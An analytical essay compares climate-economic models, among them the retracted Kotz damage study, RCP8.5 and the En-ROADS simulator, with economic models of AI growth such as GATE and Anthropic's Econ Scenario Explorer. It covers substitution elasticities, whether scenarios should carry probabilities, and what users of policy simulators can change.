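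In August 2025 Nature published a critique by Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang, who had worked on the 2015 study. They recalculated the results repeatedly, leaving out a different country each time. Omitting almost any one country made little difference, but omitting Uzbekistan cut the projected loss from 19 to 6 per cent in 2050 and from 62 to 23 per cent in 2100.

The dataset showed Uzbekistan's GDP falling by almost 90 per cent in 2000 and rising by more than 90 per cent in some regions in 2010. World Bank figures for the past 40 years range from a fall of 0.2 per cent to growth of 7.7 per cent. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces part of the problem to the use of the wrong kind of exchange rate to convert the figures for 1995 to 1999. The dataset switched to another source in 2000, and the mismatch looked like an economic collapse.

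The three PIK researchers corrected the data. They also removed growth rates that spanned two data sources and added a control for long-run economic trends. With these changes, the estimated loss by mid-century was 17 per cent, and PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) concluded that the core findings held. Hsiang objected that they had changed the method along with the data, and accused them of "changing the setup of an experiment to get the answer you want".

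The control for trends may well be an improvement, but Hsiang's criticism is fair because the headline figure doesn't show how much of the original result would have remained after the data correction alone. PIK also reported that removing Uzbekistan now left the estimate within the main range of uncertainty. This is weak reassurance because the revised range, 6 to 31 per cent, is wide enough to include a loss less than half the central estimate.

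### Twenty regions or one and a half

A second critique, Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, concerned the number of independent observations. Christof Schötz, who works at the Technical University of Munich and at PIK itself, examined the growth the model could not explain. Regions of the same country tended to do unexpectedly well or badly in the same years, with an average correlation of 0.65, where 1 would mean they moved exactly together.

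If the correlation between regions is 0.65, the average of 20 regions carries about as much information as 1.5 independent regions (20 / (1 + 19 × 0.65)). The Kotz study treated them as 20 independent regions. When Schötz allowed for the correlation, the first year in which the data could distinguish the effects of high and low emissions moved from 2049 to some time after 2100. These data cannot separate a small loss from a large one, so they do not show that warming is harmless.

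The PIK researchers accepted the criticism in part. Their revision allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart, because they found very little beyond that distance. Schötz replied that economic ties matter more than distance, and the figures in the critique support this. Regions of the same country more than 1,000 km apart had a correlation of 0.66, compared with only 0.17 for regions less than 1,000 km apart in different countries. Both sides may have measured correctly, since most pairs of distant regions lie in different countries and pull the overall average towards zero. If so, a 500 km cut-off still misses the strong links inside large countries such as China and the United States. *Rethinking Climate Econometrics* (2025) reports a similar pattern between countries. Growth in EU members that do not share a border had a correlation of 0.36, against 0.15 for neighbouring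 countries worldwide.

### The retraction and what the NGFS did

Kotz, Levermann and Wenz retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. In the notice, quoted by Retraction Watch (2025), they acknowledged that the changes were "too substantial for a correction". They planned to submit a new version for review.

The NGFS had put a notice on its website in August. On the day of the retraction, it left the scenarios in place but told users in a statement (NGFS, 2025) to bear the retraction in mind. It promised a new method for the next edition, due at the end of 2026, and announced an independent scientific advisory committee. The retraction mostly did not affect the results that cover only the cost of climate policy, because they don't use the damage function. In late October 2026, the NGFS publication list did not yet show new long-term scenarios among that year's recent items.

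Pielke (2025), in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism*, criticised the network for leaving the function in use. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* argued that a dispute over the true figure does not remove the threat. These positions are compatible. Even without Uzbekistan, the original study's loss for 2050 was 6 per cent, about four times what DICE gives for 2 °C of warming. A bank can also have good reason to use a severe damage function, because a stress test checks whether it would survive a bad outcome. But the bank should choose the severity deliberately, and here some of it came from a mistake in Uzbekistan's accounts.

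### The curve from automated tasks to output

In AI models, the curve that converts the share of tasks that machines do into economic output plays a role similar to that of a damage function. In GATE, the substitution parameter ρ determines the curve's shape.

Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour for a share f of all tasks, while the amount of human labour on each remaining task stays the same. GATE raises the labour on each task to the power ρ, adds up the results and raises the sum to the power 1/ρ. Because ρ is negative, an unlimited amount raised to that power is zero. The automated tasks therefore drop out of the sum, and the economy's combined labour input grows by a factor of

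(1 − f)^(1/ρ).

With a third of tasks automated and ρ at −0.65, this is (2/3)^(−1.54), or 1.87. The table also shows the result for 90 per cent of tasks and the effect on output if ordinary capital stays fixed.

| ρ | σ | Labour input, a third of tasks | Labour input, 90% of tasks | Output, a third of tasks | Output, 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (lowest in GATE) | 0.17 | × 1.08 | × 1.6 | × 1.05 | × 1.3 |
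| −1 (the explorer's σ) | 0.5 | × 1.5 | × 10 | × 1.3 | × 4.5 |
| −0.65 (GATE's default) | 0.61 | × 1.87 | × 35 | × 1.5 | × 10 |
| −0.2 (highest in GATE) | 0.83 | × 7.6 | × 100,000 | × 3.7 | × 1,800 |

The labour inputs at the two ends of GATE's range differ by a factor of seven when a third of tasks are automated, and by a factor of 63,000 when 90 per cent are. By comparison, Weitzman's damage function gives a loss at 6 °C of warming that is four times the loss in the 2023 version of DICE.

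GATE's simulations do not follow these figures exactly. Computing power limits the number of digital workers, which reduces the gain. The gain is larger if displaced people move to the remaining tasks.

For small improvements, ρ hardly matters. If AI raises the amount of labour by 10 per cent on a tenth of all tasks, the combined input rises by 0.8 per cent at the lowest setting and by 0.9 per cent at both the default and the highest. An economist who saw only the resulting change in total output could not tell which setting was right. The DICE and Weitzman damage functions are similarly hard to tell apart at low temperatures.

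### Where the explorer's 0.5 comes from

Korinek and colleagues take their σ of 0.5 from work by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who relied on a 2019 estimate by Anders Humlum. Humlum studied Danish manufacturers that adopted industrial robots and estimated how easily firms substituted between three broad groups of occupations. The explorer applies the number to much narrower categories, where a contract review by AI and one by a lawyer are separate inputs, each as poor a substitute for the other as for any other kind of work.

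That is hard to defend if the two reviews are equally good, because a client who needs a contract checked would need only one. A higher elasticity between them seems more natural, although AI and human work may differ enough in quality or legal responsibility to keep them well short of perfect substitutes. Korinek and colleagues do not cite separate evidence for this.

The choice of σ affects GDP less in the explorer than GATE's table might suggest. In the extreme scenario, AI speeds up 30 per cent of work by a factor of 2.2. In a simplified calculation that treats AI only as a speed-up and lets people move freely between tasks, average productivity rises by 21 per cent at a σ of 0.17, 23 per cent at 0.5 and 25 per cent at 0.83. σ has little effect on total output here because the explorer stops in 2030 and limits the gain on each task. GATE allows almost unlimited labour on automated tasks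 and continues for decades, so it reaches the range where σ largely determines total output.

### Weak links and small gains

Charles Jones, who helped build the explorer, and Christopher Tonetti argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) that bottlenecks will keep growth slow for a long time. They call the tasks that hold production back "weak links". Machines have improved much faster than people, so automation raises growth by moving tasks from people to machines. But when σ is well below 1, the tasks still done by people increasingly limit total output.

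Jones and Tonetti infer σ from evidence on how easily capital substitutes for labour in the economy as a whole, and assume a value even lower than 0.5. They fit the rest of their model to the history of automation in the United States. Growth accelerates in the model, but output is only 4 per cent higher in 2040, and 19 per cent higher in 2060, than it would be without the acceleration.

GATE's default run has growth of 23 per cent in 2027, although it too keeps σ below 1. So assuming bottlenecks does not rule out very fast growth. Jones and Tonetti base the speed of automation on past experience, while GATE's planner can buy automation as fast as the supply of chips allows. If machines took over the last human tasks within a few years, the weak links would disappear before they slowed the economy much.

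Acemoglu's low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) rests on Hulten's theorem and has little to do with σ. Under the theorem, a small improvement raises total productivity by the saving on the affected work multiplied by that work's share of the economy. Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks and would be profitable to use in 23 per cent of those within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. With an average cost saving of about 14 per cent, the productivity gain over the decade is 0.66 per cent.

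The explorer's modest scenario follows almost the same arithmetic. People use AI for 4 per cent of work, and productivity rises by 0.7 per cent. In the extreme scenario, the share is 30 per cent and the gain per task is much larger. Acemoglu and someone who expects the extreme scenario could agree about substitution and still forecast very different gains, because they disagree about how much AI will be able to do and how many firms will find it worth using. Their dispute is like one over how much the planet will warm, whereas Jones and Tonetti's disagreement with GATE is partly over the damage function.

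### How far the comparison with climate holds

Economists can get some evidence about σ before AI transforms the economy, because this elasticity affects spending on each task as well as total output. In the earlier example, where AI adds a tenth to the labour on a tenth of tasks, those tasks start with 10 per cent of spending. Their share falls to 6.5 per cent if ρ is −5, but only to 9.8 per cent if ρ is −0.2. Total output is almost the same in both cases, but the difference in spending is easy to detect. Climate researchers have no comparable way to learn about damage at 6 °C from prices at 1.5 °C.

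Such evidence measures substitution between the tasks of today's economy. To use it for an economy in which AI does 90 per cent of the work, a modeller has to assume that σ stays constant, which Golub's review of GATE questioned. A user who shares this doubt cannot represent it with the ρ slider, just as no choice of coefficient in DICE reproduces Weitzman's curve.

AI modellers have more historical evidence to draw on than climate modellers, who have no data from an economy that went through 6 °C of warming. Around 1900 about four in ten American workers were in farming, and today fewer than two in a hundred are. Machines took over most of that work, and farming's share of national spending shrank. A σ below 1 would imply this, although people also want only so much food, however rich they are.

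But mechanisation took generations, and displaced farm workers and their children found jobs that did not exist in 1900. Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE has a fixed set of tasks, although new ones could appear as automation proceeds. In a model without new tasks, even the history of farming would look like steady progress towards an economy with no work left for people. The NGFS scenarios similarly leave out long-term adaptation to a warmer climate, so both models hold people's behaviour more constant than history suggests.

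The dispute over levels and growth rates also arises in AI models. In the explorer, a one-time increase in research raises the stock of ideas in the long run but not its rate of growth, because new ideas become harder to find and research still depends on physical work that AI cannot do. Korinek and colleagues contrast this with models in which automated research speeds up further automation and growth can explode. The first few years may look much the same in either case, as with a hot year's effect on later growth. Finishing a laboratory project sooner with AI is evidence of a gain, but researchers have to track the pace of discovery for much longer to learn whether the gain was one-time or the start of an acceleration.

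## Should scenarios carry probabilities, and can events tell them apart?

A modeller can publish a scenario without saying how likely its assumptions are. Korinek and colleagues did this with the explorer's three futures, and climate modellers have done it for decades. Users still have to decide how seriously to take each scenario.

### The emissions scenarios of 2000

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century, produced with six computer models. The team that developed them held that nobody could assign a likelihood to any scenario.

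The Stanford climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in 2001 to scenarios without probabilities. An official planning a sea wall needs to know whether 5 °C of warming is a serious prospect or a remote one. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) summarises the argument of Schneider and others that if experts provide no probabilities, decision-makers will make up their own, without the techniques experts use to control well-known biases.

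In July 2001 a projection in *Science* gave 35 of the scenarios equal probability, because the IPCC had not ranked them, and put the 90 per cent range for warming at 1.7 to 4.9 °C. The American agencies that calculated the social cost of carbon in 2010 also gave equal weight to their five scenarios. With equal weights, the probability of each kind of outcome depends on how many scenarios of that kind the modellers happened to include. If one of three scenarios has high emissions, high emissions get a weight of a third. Splitting that scenario into two variants raises the weight to a half without any new evidence.

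Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied that researchers should study all potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. Nakicenovic had led the work on the IPCC scenarios. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) gave a fuller defence in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*. They accepted probabilities for climate sensitivity, which scientists can estimate from temperature records, but not for emissions, which depend on how societies develop. The 21st century, they argued, may differ from the 20th as much as the 20th did from the 19th. They also expected decision-makers to trust whichever experts' probabilities suited their own values.

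They proposed starting from a policy instead. Analysts run it through thousands of possible futures, find those in which it fails, and ask how likely these would have to be to justify a different choice. Suppose a standby insurance scheme for displaced workers costs 0.1 per cent of GDP a year and saves 2 per cent if AI causes mass unemployment, but nothing otherwise. The scheme is worth having if the chance of mass unemployment is above 5 per cent. Two officials who put that chance at 10 and 40 per cent can both support it without agreeing on the probability.

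This approach also involves subjective choices, as Lempert and colleagues acknowledged, because analysts decide which models, ranges and policies to include. It requires a specific policy to test, so someone who sees only a chart with several lines will still wonder which one the world is following.

### How a worst case became "business as usual"

In 2011 climate modellers published four new pathways for greenhouse gases. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for its extra heating in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. In it, yearly carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use rises fivefold. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, put it at about the 90th percentile of the available scenarios without climate policy.

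Many papers nevertheless called RCP8.5 "business as usual". Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who build scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. Hausfather (2019) noted in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* that a sizeable portion of recent studies of climate impacts focused on it. The 23 per cent loss that Burke and colleagues projected for 2100 and the 62 per cent loss in the retracted Kotz study both assume this level of emissions. Readers who took RCP8.5 for the expected path would have read those figures as forecasts.

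In a 2020 *Nature* article, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked researchers to stop presenting the worst-case scenario as the most likely outcome. They argued that the scenario had become less plausible every year as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the label "business as usual" but considered the change "just not very substantive".

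Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended the pathway in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that its total emissions were within 1 per cent of the historical total, and that it was the best match to current and stated policies until mid-century. The match to past emissions is weak evidence about 2100, because the pathways had had only about 15 years to diverge. The match to policies is a better reason to use RCP8.5 for planning over the next few decades, but it depends on energy-use projections that Hausfather and Peters disputed.

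The newest set of scenarios, which modelling groups will use for the IPCC's next assessment, no longer includes emissions that high. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, call the emissions of SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "implausible". They cite the falling cost of renewables, climate policy and recent emission trends. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, compared the old and new scenarios using one simple climate model:

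| | SSP5-8.5 (old highest) | High (new highest) | Medium (2025 policies continue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO2 emissions in 2100, billion tonnes a year | 126 | 55 | 34 |
| Total CO2 emissions, 2024–2100, billion tonnes | 7,600 | 3,820 | 2,814 |
| Warming in 2100, central estimate | 4.7 °C | 3.3 °C | 2.9 °C |

Hausfather attributes about 0.7 °C of the gap between SSP5-8.5 and the current-policy path to real progress on emissions. The rest, about 1 °C, exists because SSP5-8.5 was never a likely outcome. President Trump treated the change as an admission that the projections had been "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" That misreading would have been harder to make if the builders of RCP8.5 had given the scenario a low probability from the start.

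The new scenarios still carry no probabilities. Van Vuuren and colleagues require only that each one be plausible, which they define as having a "non-negligible likelihood", and they call plausibility a subjective judgement. They expect people to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between, but warn against treating the medium one as the most likely. These are already rough probability judgements, but they include no numbers that anyone could later check.

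### Probabilistic projections

The research institute Resources for the Future (RFF) supplied such probabilities for estimating the social cost of carbon. Its team combined a statistical projection of population with a statistical model of economic growth and two expert surveys, one on growth and one on emissions. The experts gave ranges rather than single forecasts. They also answered questions with known answers, so that the team could give more weight to those who judged their own uncertainty well. The team produced 10,000 possible futures up to 2300, which the Environmental Protection Agency used in its 2023 estimate of $190 a tonne.

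A regulator who needs a single price for carbon has to take a weighted average of the damage over many futures. If experts don't supply the weights, the regulator falls back on equal ones, as the agencies did in 2010. But a bank can test whether it would survive a severe scenario without knowing how probable that scenario is.

Van Vuuren and colleagues decided against this approach because it requires methods and judgements that many climate researchers do not share. Another problem is that RFF's experts took into account the climate policies they expected governments to adopt, so a government that consults the projections is partly reading a forecast of its own behaviour.

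Researchers can also use probabilities to assess scenarios that came without them. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* compares the emissions behind the main climate scenarios with probabilistic runs of four economic models and finds SSP5-8.5 unlikely in the second half of the century.

### Probabilities in AI models

Korinek and colleagues match their scenarios to published views instead of assigning them probabilities. The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate, the substantial one to forecasts that banks and consultancies made in 2023, and the extreme one to work on rapid take-off, including GATE. A user could easily treat the three as equally likely, as researchers did with the IPCC's scenarios.

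Anthropic reports that around 10 per cent of survey respondents have views in line with the extreme scenario. This is a share of people, not a 10 per cent chance of the scenario happening. If those respondents were certain it would happen, the average probability across all respondents would be 10 per cent if everyone else thought it impossible, and 28 per cent if everyone else gave it a 20 per cent chance.

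The non-profit Partnership on AI prefers to work without probabilities. Its *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* describes a workshop planned for July 2026 in which unions, companies and civil society groups would explore a slow and a fast scenario for 2030. The organisers wanted to give participants a concrete future to discuss instead of "an abstract debate about probabilities", and to look for "no-regrets" measures that make sense in both scenarios. This is close to the approach of Lempert and colleagues, but it uses two futures instead of thousands, so a measure that works in both can still fail in a future that wasn't considered.

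Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, did give probabilities in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). His model calculates how long AI will take to go from being able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. In the central case, AI that can do all of them needs a training run of about 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and AI that can do 20 per cent needs a ten-thousandth of that. GATE has close counterparts to both numbers.

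Since nobody knows the true values, the computer runs the model many times, each time with values drawn at random from ranges that Davidson chose. Overall, Davidson judged that the transition had about a 25 per cent chance of taking less than a year, a 50 per cent chance of taking less than three years and an 80 per cent chance of taking less than ten.

These probabilities express Davidson's beliefs about the inputs and the model, because there are no past transitions to count. They also depend on whether the inputs tend to move together. Suppose capability, adoption and productivity in the explorer each have a one in three chance of reaching the extreme scenario's value. If they are independent, all three reach it in about 4 per cent of cases. If they always move together, because better AI also spreads faster and saves more time, the figure is 33 per cent.

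### What surveys of experts add

Experts' answers can depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. Others were asked when machines could fully automate every *occupation*, and the 50 per cent date was 2116. The two questions are so similar that a gap of 69 years suggests many respondents did not have a settled view.

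For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger and colleagues, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed economists, AI specialists and forecasters with good track records. The typical forecast for American growth was about 2.5 per cent a year, close to the explorer's modest scenario and less than half the rate the explorer calculates from the public's answers. Economists typically expected growth to stay in single digits even if AI progressed rapidly. They disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive, so better forecasts of AI's abilities would leave much of their disagreement unresolved.

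### When the explorer's scenarios separate

Korinek and colleagues hope that new data will show which scenario the economy is following. They name four things researchers can measure: the share of tasks AI can do, the share of firms that use it, the gain per task, and the time displaced workers need to find new jobs.

Almost all the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027, partly because the model starts all three paths from the same estimates for mid-2026 and moves each input along an S-shaped curve to its value for 2030. The mid-2026 estimates are that AI can do 14 per cent of all work and that people use it for 10 per cent of that. The table shows the share of all work done with AI along each path, calculated from the paper's formula with cognitive work as 62 per cent of the total.

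| Share of all work done with AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Start of 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Start of 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17% |
| Start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

At the start of 2027, the modest and extreme scenarios differ by only one percentage point of all work, and by roughly half a per cent in productivity. Ordinary economic fluctuations could easily hide a gap that small. Climate scenarios are also slow to diverge. The IPCC cites projections in which global temperature hardly depends on the emissions scenario for the first few decades. The climate delay comes from physical inertia, whereas the explorer's comes from an assumption about how fast AI spreads, which could be wrong.

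The listed inputs are also hard to measure. The starting value for capability counts tasks for which people already use Claude a good deal, so it misses tasks that AI can do but nobody asks it to. The share of firms that use AI is a poor measure of how much they use it. Job search times for displaced workers will be the last input to become informative, because AI has not yet displaced enough people for those times to be measured well.

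Even accurate measurements would not necessarily show which scenario is happening. By the same formula, in the modest scenario people in early 2028 use AI for 14 per cent of the work it can do, compared with 19 per cent in the substantial scenario and 25 per cent in the extreme one. A true figure of 17 per cent would fall between the modest and substantial paths. To say which is more likely, an analyst needs to know how much each path could vary and how likely each was beforehand, and the explorer provides neither.

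The data so far do not show which scenario is unfolding. Ramp's figures for August 2026 showed almost no growth in the share of businesses paying for AI. According to the Partnership on AI, American employers attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, nearly double the total for all of 2025. But critics suspect some companies blame AI for cuts that really correct over-hiring after the pandemic.

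The modest scenario has roughly half a million fewer cognitive jobs in 2030 than in mid-2026, the substantial one about 4 million fewer and the extreme one about 22 million fewer. If layoffs attributed to AI continued at the pace of early 2026, they would reach about 700,000 over the same period. That is closest to the modest scenario, but layoffs are a poor measure of the total change in jobs because some of those workers find similar jobs elsewhere, and companies can also shrink by not replacing people who leave.

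### Can AI models be corrected faster?

Climate scenarios take years to revise, with modelling groups running a new coordinated round every six to seven years. The historical data behind the previous scenarios ended in 2015, but the main model runs continued until 2020, when several of the projected years had already passed. RCP8.5 appeared in 2011, and its successor stayed in the main set until 2026.

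Economic models of AI can be checked against events much sooner than climate models can. GATE's default investment figure for 2025 turned out within the year to be far above actual spending, and Anthropic can update the explorer whenever new figures on AI use appear. Axios notes that other economic shocks could still obscure the early signals.

However, identifying which scenario is under way does not show whether the model is right. If adoption stays low, the extreme scenario's assumptions will have proved wrong, but researchers still won't know whether the model calculated their consequences correctly. To test that, they would have to enter measured values for AI's abilities and use, then compare the calculated wages and unemployment with the real ones. This test would reveal little in a modest future, because the model predicts an average wage only 0.7 per cent higher by 2030. It would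 be much clearer in an extreme future, but only after the disruption had begun.

AI may also leave less time to act on what researchers learn. In the extreme scenario, the share of work done with AI rises from 7.5 per cent at the start of 2028 to 30 per cent at the start of 2030. A government that waited until 2028 for clear evidence would have about two years to set up income support for millions of people. Korinek and colleagues call preparing for potential disruption "the prudent course". That advice implies that serious disruption is likely enough to justify the cost of preparing, but they don't say how likely they think it is.

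## What do climate simulators let their users change?

The Econ Scenario Explorer has no policy levers, so officials cannot use it to compare ways of preparing for AI. Climate officials have had tools for such comparisons for more than a decade. En-ROADS shows how taxes, subsidies and other measures affect world temperature. The UK 2050 Calculator lets people design a national energy system, and webDICE let them choose the values that Nordhaus's DICE model uses to select a carbon tax.

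### How En-ROADS works

En-ROADS grew out of C-ROADS, a simpler simulator that negotiators and analysts have used since 2008 to add up countries' climate pledges. The non-profit Climate Interactive built both with the MIT Sloan School of Management and the modelling firm Ventana Systems, and describes them in *The Science Behind Our Simulators*. C-ROADS users enter emissions for six countries and groups of countries, and the model calculates warming and sea-level rise. En-ROADS treats the world as one region, but it starts with the energy prices, technologies and land use that cause emissions instead of emissions themselves.

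Both use system dynamics, a method that tracks stocks, such as coal plants or carbon in the air, and the flows that add to or drain them. En-ROADS has 18 linked submodels and recalculates its stocks about every 45 days of simulated time. Its households and firms follow rules of thumb and have limited information, unlike GATE's planner, who sees the whole future. The energy system can therefore stay out of balance for decades. A cheap new source of power does little for the climate until older equipment shuts down. Climate Interactive's *En-ROADS Dynamics* puts normal retirement of coal, oil and gas infrastructure at about 3 per cent a year. At that rate, about 40 per cent of it would still be running after 30 years.

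The main screen has sliders for each fuel, a carbon price, transport, buildings, farming and forests. *Designing for impact* (Kapmeier, Jones and Sterman, 2026) describes a layered design, with the main results and policy levers on top and about 250 parameters and 180 graphs underneath. One slider in the top layer gives the world a "huge breakthrough" in zero-carbon energy, a new source that costs no more than coal when it first reaches the market. Governments can fund research toward such a breakthrough but can't choose to have one.

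### From 3.3 °C to 1.5 °C

Every run starts from a baseline in which technology and society keep changing at their current pace and governments add no new policies. The baseline excludes countries' pledges, which governments may never carry out. *Energy Subsidies and Taxes* (Dianati and Chikofsky, 2026) used the April 2026 version, whose baseline reaches 3.3 °C of warming in 2100.

A carbon price of $19 a tonne, on its own, lowers warming by about 0.1 °C. Ending subsidies for coal, oil and gas has about the same effect and saves governments roughly $800 billion a year by 2036. If governments then spend most of the savings on renewables, raising the subsidy from 25 to 80 per cent of their cost, warming falls by another 0.1 °C.

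| Policies | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.3 °C |
| Carbon price of $19 a tonne, or no fossil fuel subsidies | 3.2 °C |
| No fossil fuel subsidies, and an 80% subsidy for renewables | 3.1 °C |
| Carbon price of $250 a tonne, and strong measures in every other sector | 1.5 °C |

The last row comes from Johnston's *1.5°C—What will it take?* (2025), which used an earlier version of the simulator. Besides the carbon price, Johnston's scenario closes 10 per cent of coal plants a year, compared with about 1 per cent in 2024, and cuts deforestation by 10 per cent a year. It also electrifies more than 60 per cent of transport by 2050 and removes up to 8 billion tonnes a year from the air later in the century. Johnston kept the default assumptions about the climate and called the scenario "back of the envelope".

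The effects of policies in En-ROADS often overlap. In another of Climate Interactive's examples, a large subsidy for renewables lowers warming by 0.10 °C and a breakthrough in a new zero-carbon source lowers it by 0.16 °C. Together they lower it by 0.23 °C instead of 0.26 °C, because renewables and the new source compete for the same customers. Cheap clean energy also reduces the overall price of energy, so people use more of it. The subsidy lowers warming by 0.10 °C if a user applies it first, but by only 0.07 °C if they apply it after the breakthrough.

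### Damages and discounting in En-ROADS

Users who disagree with the model can change its assumptions in an "Assumptions" menu, separate from the policy controls. The menu covers the climate's response to carbon dioxide, the economy, land use and the energy system. For economic damage, users can choose one of four published functions, define their own curve or switch damage off. Climate Interactive's *Damage to GDP* lists the four functions: two by Marshall Burke and colleagues, from 2015 and 2018, one by Simon Dietz and Nicholas Stern, and one by Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner.

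| Share of world output lost | 2 °C | 3 °C | 4 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE, 2023 (not on the menu) | 1.4% | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| Howard and Sterner | 4.6% | 10% | 18% |
| Dietz and Stern | 2% | 14% | 51% |
| Burke and colleagues, 2018 (default) | – | 15–25% (for 2.5–3 °C) | over 30% |

Climate Interactive chose the 2018 function as the default because it lies in the middle of the four on the menu, and calls it a conservative estimate. But the team had already excluded Nordhaus's older curves and Weitzman's as "unrealistic". Those gave the lowest damage estimates, so excluding them moved the middle upwards. The menu still includes Dietz and Stern's function, which uses Weitzman's equation and changes only the warming at which half of output is lost, from 6 °C to 4 °C.

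Some newer evidence supports leaving out the low curves. For instance, Van der Wijst and colleagues' estimate of 10 to 12 per cent at 3 °C is close to the Howard and Sterner curve. Someone who prefers DICE can imitate it with the custom option, but only if they know it is missing.

Climate Interactive added economic damage to the En‑ROADS baseline in June 2023. According to *En‑ROADS June 2023* (2023), this made the world economy 19 per cent smaller in 2100 than it would otherwise be, about five times the loss that the 2023 DICE curve gives for the same warming. A smaller economy burns less fuel, so baseline warming fell from 3.6 to 3.3 °C. A user who selects a damage function with larger losses therefore sees a lower temperature, and has to open another graph to see the economic loss.

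Switching on damage from warming also makes policies look weaker. A carbon price of $250 cuts emissions in 2050 by 30 billion tonnes a year with damage off and by 26 billion with it on. The cut is smaller with damage on because avoiding some of the warming leaves people richer, and richer people use more energy.

The graphs show the user's scenario as a blue line and the baseline as a black one, and changes in the Assumptions menu move only the blue line. If a user turns damage off and changes nothing else, the blue line rises to about 3.6 °C while the black one stays at 3.3 °C. A set of policies that prevented 0.3 °C of warming would then appear to achieve nothing. To measure a policy's effect under changed assumptions, users have to run the scenario with and without the policy and compare the results.

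En-ROADS lets users change the discount rate, but this affects only the social cost of carbon. It doesn't change emissions or temperature, because the model doesn't search for the best policy. When a user requests the social cost of carbon, the simulator runs to 2300 twice, the second time with an extra billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in the present year. It then discounts the difference in damage to its present value and divides by a billion. Users enter a single consumption discount rate, so they can't set pure time preference and the curvature of the utility function separately.

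### Criticism of En-ROADS and its makers' replies

Some critics think En-ROADS underestimates the effect of their preferred solution. Citizens' Climate Lobby recommends the simulator, but its *Hosting Climate Simulations In Your Community*, written for volunteers who campaign for a carbon price, warns that En-ROADS appears to show smaller emission cuts from such a price than most models do.

The makers generally answer criticism of En-ROADS by comparing it with larger models. Climate Interactive's *Model Comparison* finds that, under similar conditions, En-ROADS is on average as close to the models behind the central banks' NGFS scenarios as those models are to one another. This doesn't settle the complaint about carbon prices, because the other models' exact inputs are unpublished and the team adjusted En-ROADS's carbon price and other settings until its results followed the same trends.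 The comparison therefore shows that En-ROADS can reproduce the other models' emissions, but not that it would do so at the same carbon price. The team also checks En-ROADS against other models while building it, and acknowledges that the comparisons are "not fully independent validation tests". Johnston says that some other models use carbon prices well above $250, which suggests that En-ROADS may not be unusually pessimistic, although those models' scenarios may need higher prices if they include fewer other policies.

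Tests against history have a similar limit. The team uses any mismatch with past records to improve the equations, so a close fit to those records is weaker evidence than a correct forecast would be.

*EN ROADS*, a critique by a user who built an "advanced nuclear" scenario in 2023, accuses the simulator of bias against nuclear energy and objects that it omits the power lines needed to bring electricity from distant wind farms. Climate Interactive's *Model Comparison* for past years shows that the simulator counts energy lost in transmission and includes storage in the cost of wind and solar power. Neither feature represents the work of routing and building new lines. The simulator's 45-day time steps are also too long to show a calm, cold week in which turbines barely turn.

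En-ROADS gives nuclear power a small role partly because it assumes that nuclear costs fall slowly as capacity grows. Each doubling of total capacity cuts the cost of renewables by 20 per cent but that of nuclear power by only 2 per cent. After five doublings, renewables cost about a third of their starting cost, while nuclear power still costs about 90 per cent. In Climate Interactive's *Analyzing climate “silver bullets” with system dynamics*, tripling nuclear power by 2050 lowers warming by only about 0.05 °C. The difference in learning rates reflects the industries' past records, but a user who expects factory-built reactors to get cheaper quickly would reject it, and would need to change the assumption as well as the nuclear slider.

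The best-documented dispute is about the climate effect of burning wood. Most models count energy from plants as nearly carbon-neutral because new growth takes up the carbon again. In En-ROADS, subsidising bioenergy *raises* the temperature, since about 60 per cent of it comes from wood and a cut forest takes decades to grow back. The makers base this on a 2018 analysis by John Sterman, Lori Siegel and Juliette Rooney-Varga. MIT Sloan's *En-ROADS and C-ROADS in the Literature* lists their reply to a published comment on it. The effect depends heavily on where the wood comes from, because burning whole trees creates a carbon debt that lasts until the forest recovers, whereas branches and sawdust would soon have rotted and released their carbon anyway.

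The carbon price in En-ROADS does not apply to bioenergy unless the user turns on a switch in the advanced settings. Real carbon markets often exempt bioenergy too, so the default may be realistic. But a user who raises the carbon price to its maximum will leave bioenergy emissions untaxed without noticing.

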